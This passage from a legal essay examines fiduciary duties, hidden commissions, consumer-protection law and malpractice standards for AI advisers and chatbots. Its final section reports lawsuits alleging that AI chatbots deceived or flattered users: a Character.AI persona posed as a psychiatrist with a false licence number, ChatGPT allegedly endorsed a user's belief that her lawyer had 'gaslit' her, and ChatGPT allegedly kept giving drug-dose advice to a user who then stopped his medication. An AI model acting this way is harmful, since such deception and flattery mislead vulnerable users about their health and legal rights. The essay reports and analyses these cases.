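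Ally paid a $500,000 penalty, about $6 for each of its clients, and had to send the order to everyone affected. The SEC did not order disgorgement or state how much Ally's affiliates had earned, so the order does not show whether the breach was profitable even after the penalty. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Settles Charges with Robo-Adviser for Disclosure-Based Breach of Fiduciary Duty*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the SEC made no finding that investors lost money. The case is therefore a modern example of the old rule that disloyalty does not depend on loss, although the sanction was mild.

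The law firm Stradley Ronon points out that the case rested on the duty to disclose conflicts and did not test the duty of care. The same was true of all but one of the fiduciary cases that the SEC had brought under its chair, Paul Atkins. The SEC did not decide whether 30 per cent in cash was bad advice. The firm also cites SEC v. Commonwealth Equity Services (2025), in which a federal appeals court held that advisers must disclose only material conflicts, judged against all the information available to investors. It encourages advisers to challenge SEC staff who allege a conflict without showing that it is material.

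### Disclosing a conflict or removing it

Leffert's *Ally to pay $500,000 after SEC finds robo-advisor infractions* reports that after the settlement Ally had to correct its marketing but could keep the product unchanged. An adviser, like other agents, can generally rely on the client's informed consent to a conflict. This rule respects the choice of a client who would rather hold some cash than pay a fee. It works less well for the novice investors Ally was partly trying to attract, who may accept a default without reading the brochure and would struggle to estimate what holding 30 per cent in cash will cost over twenty years.

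In July 2023, under then-chair Gary Gensler, the SEC proposed a stricter rule for brokers and investment advisers. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) describes the rule as meant to prevent firms from using predictive technology, including AI, to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investors. For example, a trading app might learn which notifications make a customer trade more often and send her those, because the firm earns money on every trade.

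The proposal would have required a firm to identify the predictive technology it used with investors, check whether that technology took the firm's own interests into account, and decide whether this put those interests ahead of the investor's. If it did, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect, and disclosure alone would not have been enough. The trading app could eliminate its conflict by no longer using trading revenue to choose notifications, or neutralise it by still using that data but giving the customer's interests enough weight that the data no longer biased the choice against her.

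The Insured Retirement Institute, a retirement-income trade association, objected that the rule would impose broad and prescriptive burdens on the use of technology and discourage innovation, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. Other critics complained that the definition of predictive technology was broad enough to include an ordinary spreadsheet, and that the SEC was abandoning its reliance on disclosure. The complaint about breadth had merit, because a firm that had to examine every calculation behind its advice might spend much of its effort on tools that posed no danger. But a narrower definition could have fixed that while keeping the requirement to remove serious conflicts.

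The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others. In its withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), it said any future action would need a new proposal. Swan and Appelman (2025), in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*, add that the SEC would have to let the public comment again.

Eliminating a conflict can also be hard. Schwab used preset cash allocations, so an inspector who looked only at the software's input data might have found nothing about the bank's profits. The conflict came from the people who chose the percentage. Schwab could have removed it by having someone with no stake in the bank's income set the allocation, or by charging an open fee and passing the interest on to clients. A useful check is whether the firm would have chosen the same percentage if its bank earned nothing from the cash.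 Disclosure doesn't require the firm to say, but the client needs to know this to judge the advice.

### How far the precedent extends

Robo-advisers are unusually easy to regulate because they do a narrow job and their trading records allow an examiner to count wash sales or calculate how much cash a client held. A general-purpose assistant might discuss pensions, medical symptoms and travel in one afternoon, and nobody keeps a record of what it would have recommended if no company had paid its provider. Most providers of such assistants have no licence to advise and no regulator with a standing right to examine their advice. Without inspections like those at Schwab, users would depend on whistle-blowers, journalists or lawsuits to uncover a hidden conflict of interest.

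Regulators have mostly told licensed firms that their existing duties apply when they use generative AI. The European Securities and Markets Authority told investment firms this in May 2024 and stressed that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions made with AI. The following month FINRA, which oversees American brokers, told its members that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. The SEC's early AI cases also resembled its robo-adviser cases. In March 2024 two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. Manatt reports that automated investment services are among the SEC's examination priorities for fiscal year 2026.

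Fiduciary duties are harder to enforce on generative systems than on robo-advisers. An examiner can compare a robo-adviser's portfolios with its brochure, but a generative system may give different advice when a client rewords her question, so a firm would have to test a large sample of conversations to know whether it had described the system accurately.

Senator Mark R. Warner told the US Treasury in a letter that AI agents, especially in finance, should owe a duty of loyalty to the person they act for (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Ahead of Hearing with Secretary Bessent, Warner Encourages Treasury to Better Understand*, 2026). He asked how existing liability laws would treat fraud and mistakes when an agent makes payments, and how banks should supervise the outside companies that supply their AI. The letter does not specify which company would owe the duty.

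The Advisers Act applies less clearly to a general-purpose assistant that tells a user which funds to buy. The provider may be giving investment advice for pay, particularly if the user has a subscription, but it can argue that it is not in the business of advising on securities. In Lowe v. SEC (1985), the Supreme Court held that publishers of genuine, impersonal investment newsletters are not investment advisers under the Act. An assistant that answers general questions about index funds resembles a newsletter, but one that asks about the user's debts, age and retirement plans before recommending a portfolio does much the same job as a robo-adviser. Its provider therefore has a weaker claim to the publishers' exclusion.

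## Suing over disloyalty

No regulator routinely inspects the advice of general-purpose assistants, so a user who suspects disloyalty has to make the case herself, even though the provider holds most of the evidence on every point. She must show that the provider owed her a duty of loyalty and had a conflict of interest or a secret benefit. If she wants compensation, she must also show that the conflict affected the recommendation and that the recommendation caused her a loss.

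In an invented example, a shopping assistant steers 1,000,000 purchases to a partner shop. Each buyer pays $3 more than the same product costs elsewhere. The shop pays $2 of this to the assistant's provider as a commission and keeps $1.

### Proving the claim

As evidence of a fiduciary duty, the user has the advertisements that led her to trust the assistant, the terms of service and perhaps a saved conversation in which the assistant offered to find her the best price. The provider's internal research may show how many users buy the assistant's recommendations without checking them, and whether the provider wanted them to.

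Boine doubts that judges will treat AI companies as fiduciaries unless their product directly replaces a human fiduciary. She takes some encouragement from a 2020 complaint by the Massachusetts Securities Division, which accused the trading app Robinhood of breaching a fiduciary duty. But Massachusetts had imposed that duty on brokers by regulation earlier that year, and Robinhood settled in 2024 for $7.5 million, so the case does not show that a court would find the duty without such a rule.

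The conflict is harder to prove. The user can see which shop the assistant recommended and what it charged, but the provider and the shop hold the contract and the payment records. She needs some of these facts before she can sue, because US federal courts dismiss complaints that do not allege enough to make the claim plausible. She can demand documents from the other side only in discovery, which normally comes later. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same difficulty for a business that suspects an AI supplier of training on its data. A user who does not know about the commission may never reach discovery.

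She then has to show that the commission caused the recommendation. One conversation proves little, since the partner shop may have been a reasonable choice. The provider has the system prompt, the ranking rules and the records of other conversations. If the shop's share of recommended purchases rose from 20 to 60 per cent in the week the contract began, and its prices had not changed, a court could infer that the payment caused the rise.

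Even the system prompt might not mention the shop, because, as Boine warns, a company can pursue a forbidden goal through a proxy. The provider could tell the assistant to favour shops with a particular checkout system, knowing that only its partner uses it. Cheong and colleagues add that, without internal logs and developer prompts, an outsider cannot tell whether a harmful output resulted from poor testing, a risk the company knowingly took or a deliberate trade-off.

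Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof when the defendant controls the evidence. Fiduciary law already does this in a similar way, often requiring a fiduciary who has dealt with the principal for his own benefit to prove that the transaction was fair. Under such a rule, the user would have to prove that the provider received a commission, and the provider would have to prove that it made no difference. They also cite the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which combines strict liability with presumptions in the claimant's favour. But the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone who overpaid for a kettle.

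### Damages or disgorgement

The choice between damages and disgorgement matters most when a loss is hard to prove, which was the issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). Ongkaruck Sripetch had run fraudulent schemes involving at least 20 penny-stock companies, and the SEC sought more than $4.1 million of his gains. He objected that the SEC had not shown that investors lost money, but the court unanimously held that it did not have to. As one example, the court cited a 1946 Virginia case in which a coal company used its right of way across a man's land to haul coal it had no right to haul there.

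In the shopping example, damages are $3 per buyer, or $3 million in total. The provider can be liable for the full amount even though the shop kept a third of it. Disgorgement is $2 million, less any costs the court lets the provider deduct, and the provider owes it even if nobody overpaid. Buyers who can prove they overpaid would therefore choose damages. Disgorgement is more useful when the price was fair or nobody can establish what the product cost elsewhere that day. It may also spare buyers the tracing step, because the duty of loyalty is strict.

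*Sripetch* concerned a regulator's powers, but the court relied on traditional principles that also apply to private claims. Regulatory Oversight (2026) reports that Justice Thomas, in a separate opinion, distinguished SEC disgorgement from the older remedy that requires fiduciaries to account for their profits, partly because the SEC often keeps much of the money. He would let defendants facing SEC disgorgement demand a jury. His point about who keeps the money would not apply to users who recovered the commission for themselves.

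### Why repayment is a weak deterrent

Suppose that courts and regulators catch one breach in ten. The provider earns $2 million from every scheme like this one and has to return it only once in ten times, so disgorgement leaves it with an average profit of $1.8 million. To make the scheme unprofitable, the sanction multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain:

sanction > gain ÷ chance of detection = $2 million ÷ 0.1 = $20 million

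This reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment. The table shows the provider's average profit at two detection rates.

| Sanction when caught | Average profit if one breach in ten is caught | Average profit if one in two is caught |
|---|---|---|
| Disgorgement, $2 million | $1.8 million | $1 million |
| Damages, $3 million | $1.7 million | $0.5 million |
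| $20 million | Nothing | Loss of $8 million |

If the chance of detection rises to one in two, any sanction above $4 million is enough to deter the breach. Making breaches easier to detect can therefore deter them as much as raising the penalty does. The calculation assumes that the company cares only about average profit and knows its chances of being caught, which is rarely true. Losing customers is also part of the sanction, so a company that fears a scandal may need less deterrence from the courts.

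A US court could reach $20 million by adding $17 million in punitive damages to the $3 million in compensation. Most states reserve punitive damages for fraud, malice or similarly serious misconduct. The Supreme Court said in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, and $17 million is less than six times $3 million. If nobody overpaid, there is no compensation on which to base punitive damages, and states differ on whether disgorgement can support them instead. Schwab's $187 million settlement was about 3.6 times the sum it disgorged. By the same arithmetic, a penalty of that multiple would deter a firm only if it expected to be caught more than about 28 per cent of the time.

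### Small losses and standard terms

Few people will sue over $3. The usual answer is a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position and the lawyers take their fee from the total recovered. The rules on standing and the provider's terms of service can both hinder such a suit.

To sue in federal court, a person must have suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. Overpaying by $3 is enough. A buyer who paid a fair price and wants the provider's secret commission is in a weaker position than the SEC was in *Sripetch*, because a private claimant must show her own injury. In *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), the Supreme Court held that pensioners could not sue their plan's managers over alleged breaches of fiduciary duty, because their fixed pensions would be the same whether they won or lost. That year, a federal appeals court in California allowed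 Facebook users to sue the company for tracking their browsing. It held that state law gave them a stake in profits unjustly earned from their data, even if they had lost no money. State courts are not bound by the federal rule, and some hear claims that federal courts would reject.

Many consumer contracts require arbitration, a private hearing instead of a court case, and forbid users from combining their claims. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024 did both. The Supreme Court upheld such a clause in AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Justice Breyer, dissenting, quoted an earlier judge's remark that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30". Two years later, in American Express v. Italian Colors, the court enforced a class-action waiver even though proving an individual claim would cost more than the claimant could win.

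Companies defend arbitration as quicker and cheaper than court. That may be true for a customer with a $5,000 dispute, but a customer who would have to arbitrate a $3 overcharge usually doesn't file a claim. Lawyers have sometimes used arbitration clauses to put pressure on companies by filing thousands of individual cases at once, each with a fee that the company must pay. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery firm DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers, which meant about $9.5 million in fees. Many companies have since rewritten their terms so that such claims proceed in batches.

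OpenAI's 2024 terms limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. This cap would not affect a claim over a $3 overcharge, but it would severely limit what someone steered into an expensive mortgage could recover. Courts in many states will not enforce a cap against fraud or deliberate wrongdoing, but to prove either, the user would again need evidence of how the company made its decisions.

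The terms may also mention that the provider receives payments from partners. Under the American Law Institute's conditions for consent, that disclosure is far too general to excuse a particular commission. But in arbitration, the arbitrator decides whether the disclosure is enough, and a court can rarely correct the arbitrator's legal errors.

### Whether consent should excuse a conflict

As with robo-advisers, informed consent would give the provider a defence and let the buyer choose a free service over one that charges a fee. Software also allows more precise requests for consent than a human broker could make. Before each purchase, the assistant could display the $2 commission beside the name of a shop selling the same product for $3 less.

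Unread disclosures are as much a problem here as with robo-advisers. According to Cheong and colleagues, Richards and Hartzog proposed a duty of loyalty partly because relying on notice and consent is widely discredited. The provider also designs the request for consent, and can test different wordings on millions of users until it finds one that most accept.

Disclosure can even make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this than when they kept it secret, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The managers who set a program's instructions might feel that disclosure licensed them to exaggerate, although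 the program itself would not.

Consent to a conflict of interest is easiest to defend when the provider can say how much the user stands to lose. A shopper can decide whether a convenient checkout is worth $3. But a user who asks which treatment to discuss with her doctor cannot estimate the harm from a slight bias towards a sponsor's drug, and telling her that the sponsor pays does not help her correct for it. There is a good argument for banning the payment in cases like hers.

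### Enforcing a promise of loyalty as consumer protection

Consumer-deception law reaches some of the same conduct without a fiduciary relationship. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. As the law firm Reed Smith summarises the standard, the FTC must show:

- a representation, omission or practice
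- that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer
- and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what she does or buys.

The FTC does not have to show that any particular consumer was deceived, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes, nor does it have to prove intent. Suppose the provider in the example had announced that payments never affect its recommendations, much as OpenAI has promised that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The FTC would need to prove that the statement was false, and shoppers would plainly care about it. The FTC can demand documents before it files a case, so it could read the partner contract and the system prompt that the user could not get. An arbitration clause would not stop the FTC, because it never agreed to the terms.

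A close precedent comes from before AI assistants. In 2020 the loan-comparison website LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 after the FTC alleged that the site sold lenders higher positions in rankings it described as objective and unaffected by compensation.

A provider that promised nothing could still be liable for failing to disclose something. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, accepts that an AI system's product advice may be deceptive if it is based on a hidden financial interest. It compares such advice with undisclosed advertising in search results.

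In July 2026 the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) proposed applying section 5 more broadly. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the theory is that AI companies have marketed their products as giving the best answer they can, so a company deceives users if it deliberately steers answers towards some other objective without telling them. Ordinary mistakes do not count as deception. A disclosure must be prominent enough to change what users expect, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The further the product departs from those expectations, the more prominent the disclosure must be.

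The FTC (2026) said the proposal responds to companies that distort answers for "undisclosed ideological objectives". It did not mention paid recommendations, but its reasoning applies at least as well to hidden commissions. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) want the FTC to withdraw the statement because it would let a government agency judge which answers are accurate, which they say violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. But they accept that the FTC may police companies' marketing claims. A case about a false promise over payment is therefore safer than one about biased answers, because the FTC can prove the promise false without deciding what the right answer was.

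### What the FTC can recover

The FTC has limited power to make companies pay. It can order a company to stop violating section 5, but it generally cannot fine the company for a first violation. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in AMG Capital Management v. FTC, it also cannot go straight to federal court for refunds in an ordinary deception case. It must first obtain a final cease-and-desist order in its own proceedings and then bring a second case in court (DLA Piper, 2026). It must also persuade the court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

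Penalties become serious only when a company violates an order it is already under. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 per violation, so penalties for 377 violations could reach the $20 million in the example, although courts often award less than the maximum. A provider may therefore pay little for its first false promise unless it agrees to pay in a settlement.

Recent AI cases fit this pattern. The FTC accused Workado of claiming that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 per cent accurate when it was only 53 per cent accurate. According to the law firm Benesch, Workado had to stop making the claim, notify customers and accept monitoring, but paid no penalty. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a case against a media company and two marketing firms that sold "Active Listening", a service that supposedly targeted advertisements using conversations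 picked up by people's devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists resold at a markup. The three companies agreed to pay $930,000 in total. Air AI, which sold business software with allegedly false promises of income, accepted an $18 million judgment, but AI Law Wiki (2026) reports that its operators must pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the rest.

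DiResta finds that the FTC has become less willing to restrict AI tools over how people might misuse them, but still pursues false claims about what products do. A false promise that payment does not affect an assistant's answers falls in the second group, though none of the cases he reviews concerned one. The provider could avoid the problem by dropping the promise and disclosing its commissions prominently, and section 5 would then let it keep favouring its partner.

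Individuals cannot sue under section 5, but they can sue under similar laws in most states. New York's lets a deceived consumer claim her actual loss or $50, whichever is greater. For a million buyers, that would come to $50 million, well above the deterrent sum, but arbitration clauses and class-action waivers apply to these claims too.

### The European equivalent

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 also prohibits misleading statements and omissions without requiring a fiduciary relationship. Since 2022, its list of practices that are always unfair has included showing search results without clearly disclosing that a seller paid for a higher position. This rule probably covers a ranked list of products from a shopping assistant. It less clearly covers a single recommendation made during a conversation, though failing to disclose that a seller paid for the recommendation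 could still be a misleading omission.

The directive also makes proof easier. A court or authority can require a company to support a factual claim with evidence, and can treat the claim as false if the evidence is missing or inadequate. A provider that promised impartial recommendations might therefore have to produce records showing that they were impartial.

When authorities in several member states act together, the maximum fine must be at least 4 per cent of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned. A company with $500 million in turnover there could therefore be fined $20 million for a first offence. EU law also treats many clauses that force consumers into arbitration as unfair. Since 2023, approved consumer organisations have been able to sue on behalf of large groups.

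The directive, however, entitles consumers to compensation for harm, so a buyer who paid a fair price would have little to claim. Germany partly fills this gap by letting consumer bodies sue for the profit from certain unfair practices. But the profit must have come at the expense of many buyers, and the money goes to the federal budget.

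## Malpractice standards for the care software takes

Software can also harm a user by giving bad advice, even when it has no conflict of interest. The user's claim then rests on the duty of care, and the court needs a standard to judge the advice against. For doctors and lawyers, courts have traditionally used the customs of the profession. Software does not belong to a profession, and scholars disagree about what standard should apply to it.

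### How malpractice differs from ordinary negligence

A person is negligent if she takes less care than a reasonable person would in the same circumstances. Following the custom of a trade helps a defendant, but she can still be negligent because the whole trade may be careless. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned their crews about. Few tug owners supplied working radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable.

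Malpractice is negligence by a professional, and courts have traditionally deferred more to professionals than to other defendants. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) explains that the jury decides only whether the professional departed from the customs of the field, not whether those customs are sensible. The parties normally need expert witnesses to establish those customs. A minority school of thought can count as customary, so a doctor is not negligent merely because most colleagues would have chosen another treatment. A contract cannot waive malpractice claims, which would matter to users whose terms of service cap the provider's liability.

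*Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) gives two traditional reasons for this deference. Jurors may not understand medicine well enough to judge it, and doctors supposedly put their patients' interests ahead of their own income. The Arizona Supreme Court relied on the second reason in 1985 to explain why doctors, unlike car engineers, may set their own standard. Peters doubts that doctors still deserve this trust, citing evidence that physicians who own a laboratory or X-ray facility order the tests it performs far more often than other physicians do.

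Medical custom can also lag behind the evidence. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar reduces the complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of annual tests. By 2000, according to Peters, about 40 per cent of states judged doctors by reasonable care instead of custom. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, the American Law Institute's new restatement, from 2024, also adopts a "reasonable physician" standard, which custom informs but does not determine.

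### Four yardsticks for software

Suppose a program answers questions about medicines. Pharmacists make 200 mistakes in every 10,000 answers and the program makes 100, but ten of those are mistakes no pharmacist would make. In one, it recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, to a user who mentioned a penicillin allergy twenty messages earlier. The best rival program makes 50 mistakes and would have taken the allergy into account. The developer and its competitors all ran the same tests, which didn't cover long conversations. The user has a severe reaction and sues.

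| Yardstick | What the court would ask | Result for the allergic user |
|---|---|---|
| A competent professional | Would a competent pharmacist have given this answer? | She wins |
| The best available system | Would the best program have avoided this mistake? | She wins |
| The developer's process | Did the developer build and test the program as a reasonable developer would? | She loses if custom decides, but may win if the jury can find the custom careless |
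| Measured performance | Does the program make few enough mistakes overall? | She loses |

Ryan Abbott, a law professor whom Choi cites, would treat the software like a person and judge what it did instead of how the company designed it. Pharmacists could then testify about the software's answer without understanding the program. The user would also get the same protection as a pharmacist's customer, in line with Ayres and Balkin's view that using AI should not lower anyone's duty of care. But the developer would get no credit under this standard for the mistakes its program avoids, and the standard could delay a product that would halve the total number of mistakes.

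A human standard may also become too lenient as software improves. Bryant Walker Smith, writing about self-driving cars, expected courts to ask whether either a human driver or a comparable automated system could have done better. But comparing every program with the best one would be harsh, because all developers but one could be liable for the difference, and a new model might change the standard within months.

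Mark Geistfeld suggested a performance test for self-driving cars: a manufacturer might escape liability if its cars were at least twice as safe as human drivers. The medicine program just meets that standard if the court counts mistakes, since it makes 100 per 10,000 answers and pharmacists make 200, but it may fail if the court counts harm. Suppose an ordinary mistake does one unit of harm and each of the program's ten strange mistakes does 20. Pharmacists then cause 200 units of harm per 10,000 answers, while the program causes 90 + (10 × 20) = 290. The program does more harm than the pharmacists whenever a strange mistake is more than 11 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

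A Utah pilot that lets software from Nolla Health prescribe acne medicines sets both an average standard and an absolute limit. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that physicians review every prescription at first and may eventually review a sample of as little as 10 per cent. To reach that stage, the software must achieve 95 per cent concordance, evidently with the physicians' decisions, and miss no "hard stops", which in clinical software are conditions that block a prescription. An allergy would be an obvious example, so the medicine program would fail despite its good average. A weakness of the concordance test is that software loses marks for disagreeing with a physician who is wrong.

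General-purpose chatbots may not yet outperform physicians on average, as the software in this example does. In a study co-authored by Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, physicians judged common language models' diagnoses accurate about 76 per cent of the time. She told Spotlight PA that the models' error rate was more than double that of an average physician (*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, 2026).

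### When a developer should add another check

Judging the developer's process requires a way to decide which precautions were worth taking. Judge Hand supplied one in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

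B < P × L

The developer of the medicine program could add a second program that compares each recommendation with everything the user has said about her allergies. Suppose this costs one cent per answer, including the cost of false alarms, and that a serious reaction causes a loss of $200,000. To estimate P, the developer needs four figures:

- The program makes a strange mistake in 1 answer in 1,000.
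- One user in 20 follows the mistaken advice.
- One in 100 of those users has a serious reaction.
- The check would catch half of the mistakes.

Multiplying these gives a P of 1 in 4 million. P × L is therefore five cents, and the developer should add the check. Over 50 million answers a year, it would cost $500,000 and prevent losses of $2.5 million. But if only one user in 500 follows the mistaken advice, P falls to 1 in 100 million and P × L to a fifth of a cent. The check would then cost five times as much as the harm it prevents.

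The developer can measure the first and last of these figures in testing, although Choi notes that AI systems often perform worse in use than in tests. The middle two depend on what people do after they close the program. In CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, researchers at Binghamton University say that no record of the harm exists outside the platform and that users have no channel for reporting it.

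Ruling out rare harms also takes a lot of data. To be 95 per cent confident that serious reactions occur in fewer than 1 in 4 million answers, the developer would have to follow up about 12 million answers and find none. By the time it finished, it may well have replaced the model. A court could instead require cheap checks wherever the possible loss is grave, without waiting for a reliable estimate of P.

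### Treating AI developers as professionals

Choi would extend malpractice law to an occupation if it meets three conditions. The work must depend on judgement because the science is inexact, some bad outcomes must be unavoidable even when the work is competent, and society must need the service anyway. He does not consider degrees, licences or codes of ethics essential. He thinks the doctrine exists because jurors who see only a dead patient or a lost case are too quick to blame the professional.

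In earlier work Choi concluded that ordinary software developers meet all three conditions. He is less sure about the people who build AI models. They choose a model's structure, training settings and data partly by trial and error. But much of their other work is routine, and they can measure the results more easily than ordinary programmers can. Harmful mistakes are unavoidable because a model only approximates the world. In 2024, however, Choi did not think society depended on AI services the way it depends on medicine or law.

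Choi therefore recommends strict liability for the time being, meaning that a company pays for the harm its AI causes even if it took reasonable care. He compares this with the American Law Institute's treatment of aviation in 1938 as an "ultrahazardous" activity, partly because flying was not yet a common or essential way to travel. Once AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would apply the malpractice standard where experts still disagree and ordinary negligence where they agree. A review of his article, published in the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell, also supports strict liability in the near term.

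Society may already depend on AI more than it did when Choi wrote. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that detected AI writing in more than 18 per cent of court filings by people without lawyers. Under Choi's scheme, growing dependence would make it harder to sue developers, because users would have to prove that developers breached some standard.

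Sharma (2025) wants AI engineers to become an organised profession with its own governing institutions. She argues that a new standard of care would probably not change how engineers work unless the field's culture changed too.

One objection is that AI developers have no settled practice for a court to enforce. Choi reports that they vary considerably in how they gather training data, and that AI testing "is not yet a mature science". His partial answer is that the malpractice standard tolerates rival schools, and that courts first applied it when medicine was bitterly divided. But an expert witness still has to know what other practitioners do, and AI companies keep much of their testing secret. The people who know most about it tend to work for the defendant or its competitors.

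A settled practice could be worse for users than none, because a standard based on custom would excuse every developer if they all saved money by not testing long conversations. The Arizona court's reason for not trusting car engineers to set their own standard applies equally to companies competing to sell AI. The rule in The T.J. Hooper is safer, because it lets a jury consider the industry's custom and still find it careless.

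### Professionals who rely on software

The law is more settled when a licensed professional uses the software, because the professional remains responsible for the work. In Mata v. Avianca (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Under the federal rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. The judge said there was nothing inherently improper about using AI, but fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 for failing to make that inquiry and then standing by the cases when challenged.

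The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. Courts have also imposed heavier sanctions on lawyers who cite invented cases. In Johnson v. Dunn (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines were not stopping the practice, so she removed three lawyers from the case and referred the matter to the state bar. These sanctions are easy to justify under Judge Hand's test, because looking up a citation takes a few minutes and a false one can mislead a court.

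Checking medical software can be much harder. Doctors lose the time the software was supposed to save if they repeat its entire analysis of a scan, but they add no protection if they accept the result without thinking. According to Holland & Knight, California's AB 1979 requires licensed providers to use independent professional judgement when AI informs their decisions, and bars AI from performing licensed clinical functions on its own.

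The professional's role also affects the supplier's liability. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, a drug company normally meets its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor who prescribes the drug. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, a 2018 conference paper, explains that a skilled professional between the manufacturer and the patient can break the chain of causation back to the manufacturer. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 similarly exempts some medical software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration if a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

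This arrangement protects patients only if the professional has the time and information to disagree. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an analysis by the law firm ZwillGen, imagines one financial adviser supervising 10,000 AI-managed accounts. If she works 2,000 hours a year, she can spend 12 minutes on each client. Her signature should not relieve the supplier of liability for decisions she could not have reviewed. ZwillGen adds that the professional is the only one in the chain who owes loyalty directly to the client, so supervision in name only weakens that protection too.

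### Chatbots that advise people directly

When a chatbot advises someone directly, no professional checks its answer or carries malpractice insurance. Several recent lawsuits rely on laws against practising a profession without a licence rather than on malpractice law. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which runs the role-playing site Character.AI, over a user-created character called Emilie. According to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*, the state alleges that Emilie claimed to be a psychiatrist, offered to perform assessments and gave a false licence number. The company says that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer.

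The state does not have to prove that Emilie's advice was bad, because the statute quoted in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) lets a court stop unlicensed practice without evidence that anyone was injured. This makes the case easier to bring but makes the law a poor test of care, since a chatbot can give dangerous advice without claiming to be a doctor. Spotlight PA found that chatbots on five other companion and role-playing sites gave false licence numbers, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be doctors in the same circumstances.

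In Nippon Life v. OpenAI, the plaintiff is the legal opponent of the person ChatGPT advised. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with Nippon Life, and her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it. According to the complaint, ChatGPT agreed that the lawyer had "gaslit" her. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings, including one with an invented citation. Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and helping her abuse the legal process. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that the insurer is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

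OpenAI calls ChatGPT a tool that improves access to justice and argues that the software cannot have the knowledge or intent these claims require. Nippon Life responds that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, and cites Gervais and Nay's evidence that AI agents pursue goals persistently. Kalish notes that Illinois has a 1917 law against corporations practising law, which seems to fit the case better, but Nippon Life sued under an older law aimed at unlicensed individuals. The case was still pending in October 2026. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* considers the licensing claim a distraction, because a court could decide whether OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings without deciding whether software can practise law.

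The access argument is persuasive for people who cannot afford a lawyer, because comparing software with a competent professional is unrealistic if the alternative is no advice at all. But Dela Torre already had a lawyer, and according to the insurer, the lawyer's advice was correct.

Users' own lawsuits deal more directly with the care a chatbot should take. David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT advised him on drug doses and supported his decision to stop taking a mood stabiliser before he was admitted to hospital. In his complaint, quoted by CBS News, he argues that "a reasonable AI product" would have recognised that the questions were beyond its competence and referred him to a professional. That standard is modelled on the competent professional, who knows when to refer a patient elsewhere. He acknowledges in the complaint that ChatGPT sometimes told him to follow his doctor's orders,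 but says that it kept advising him about drugs.

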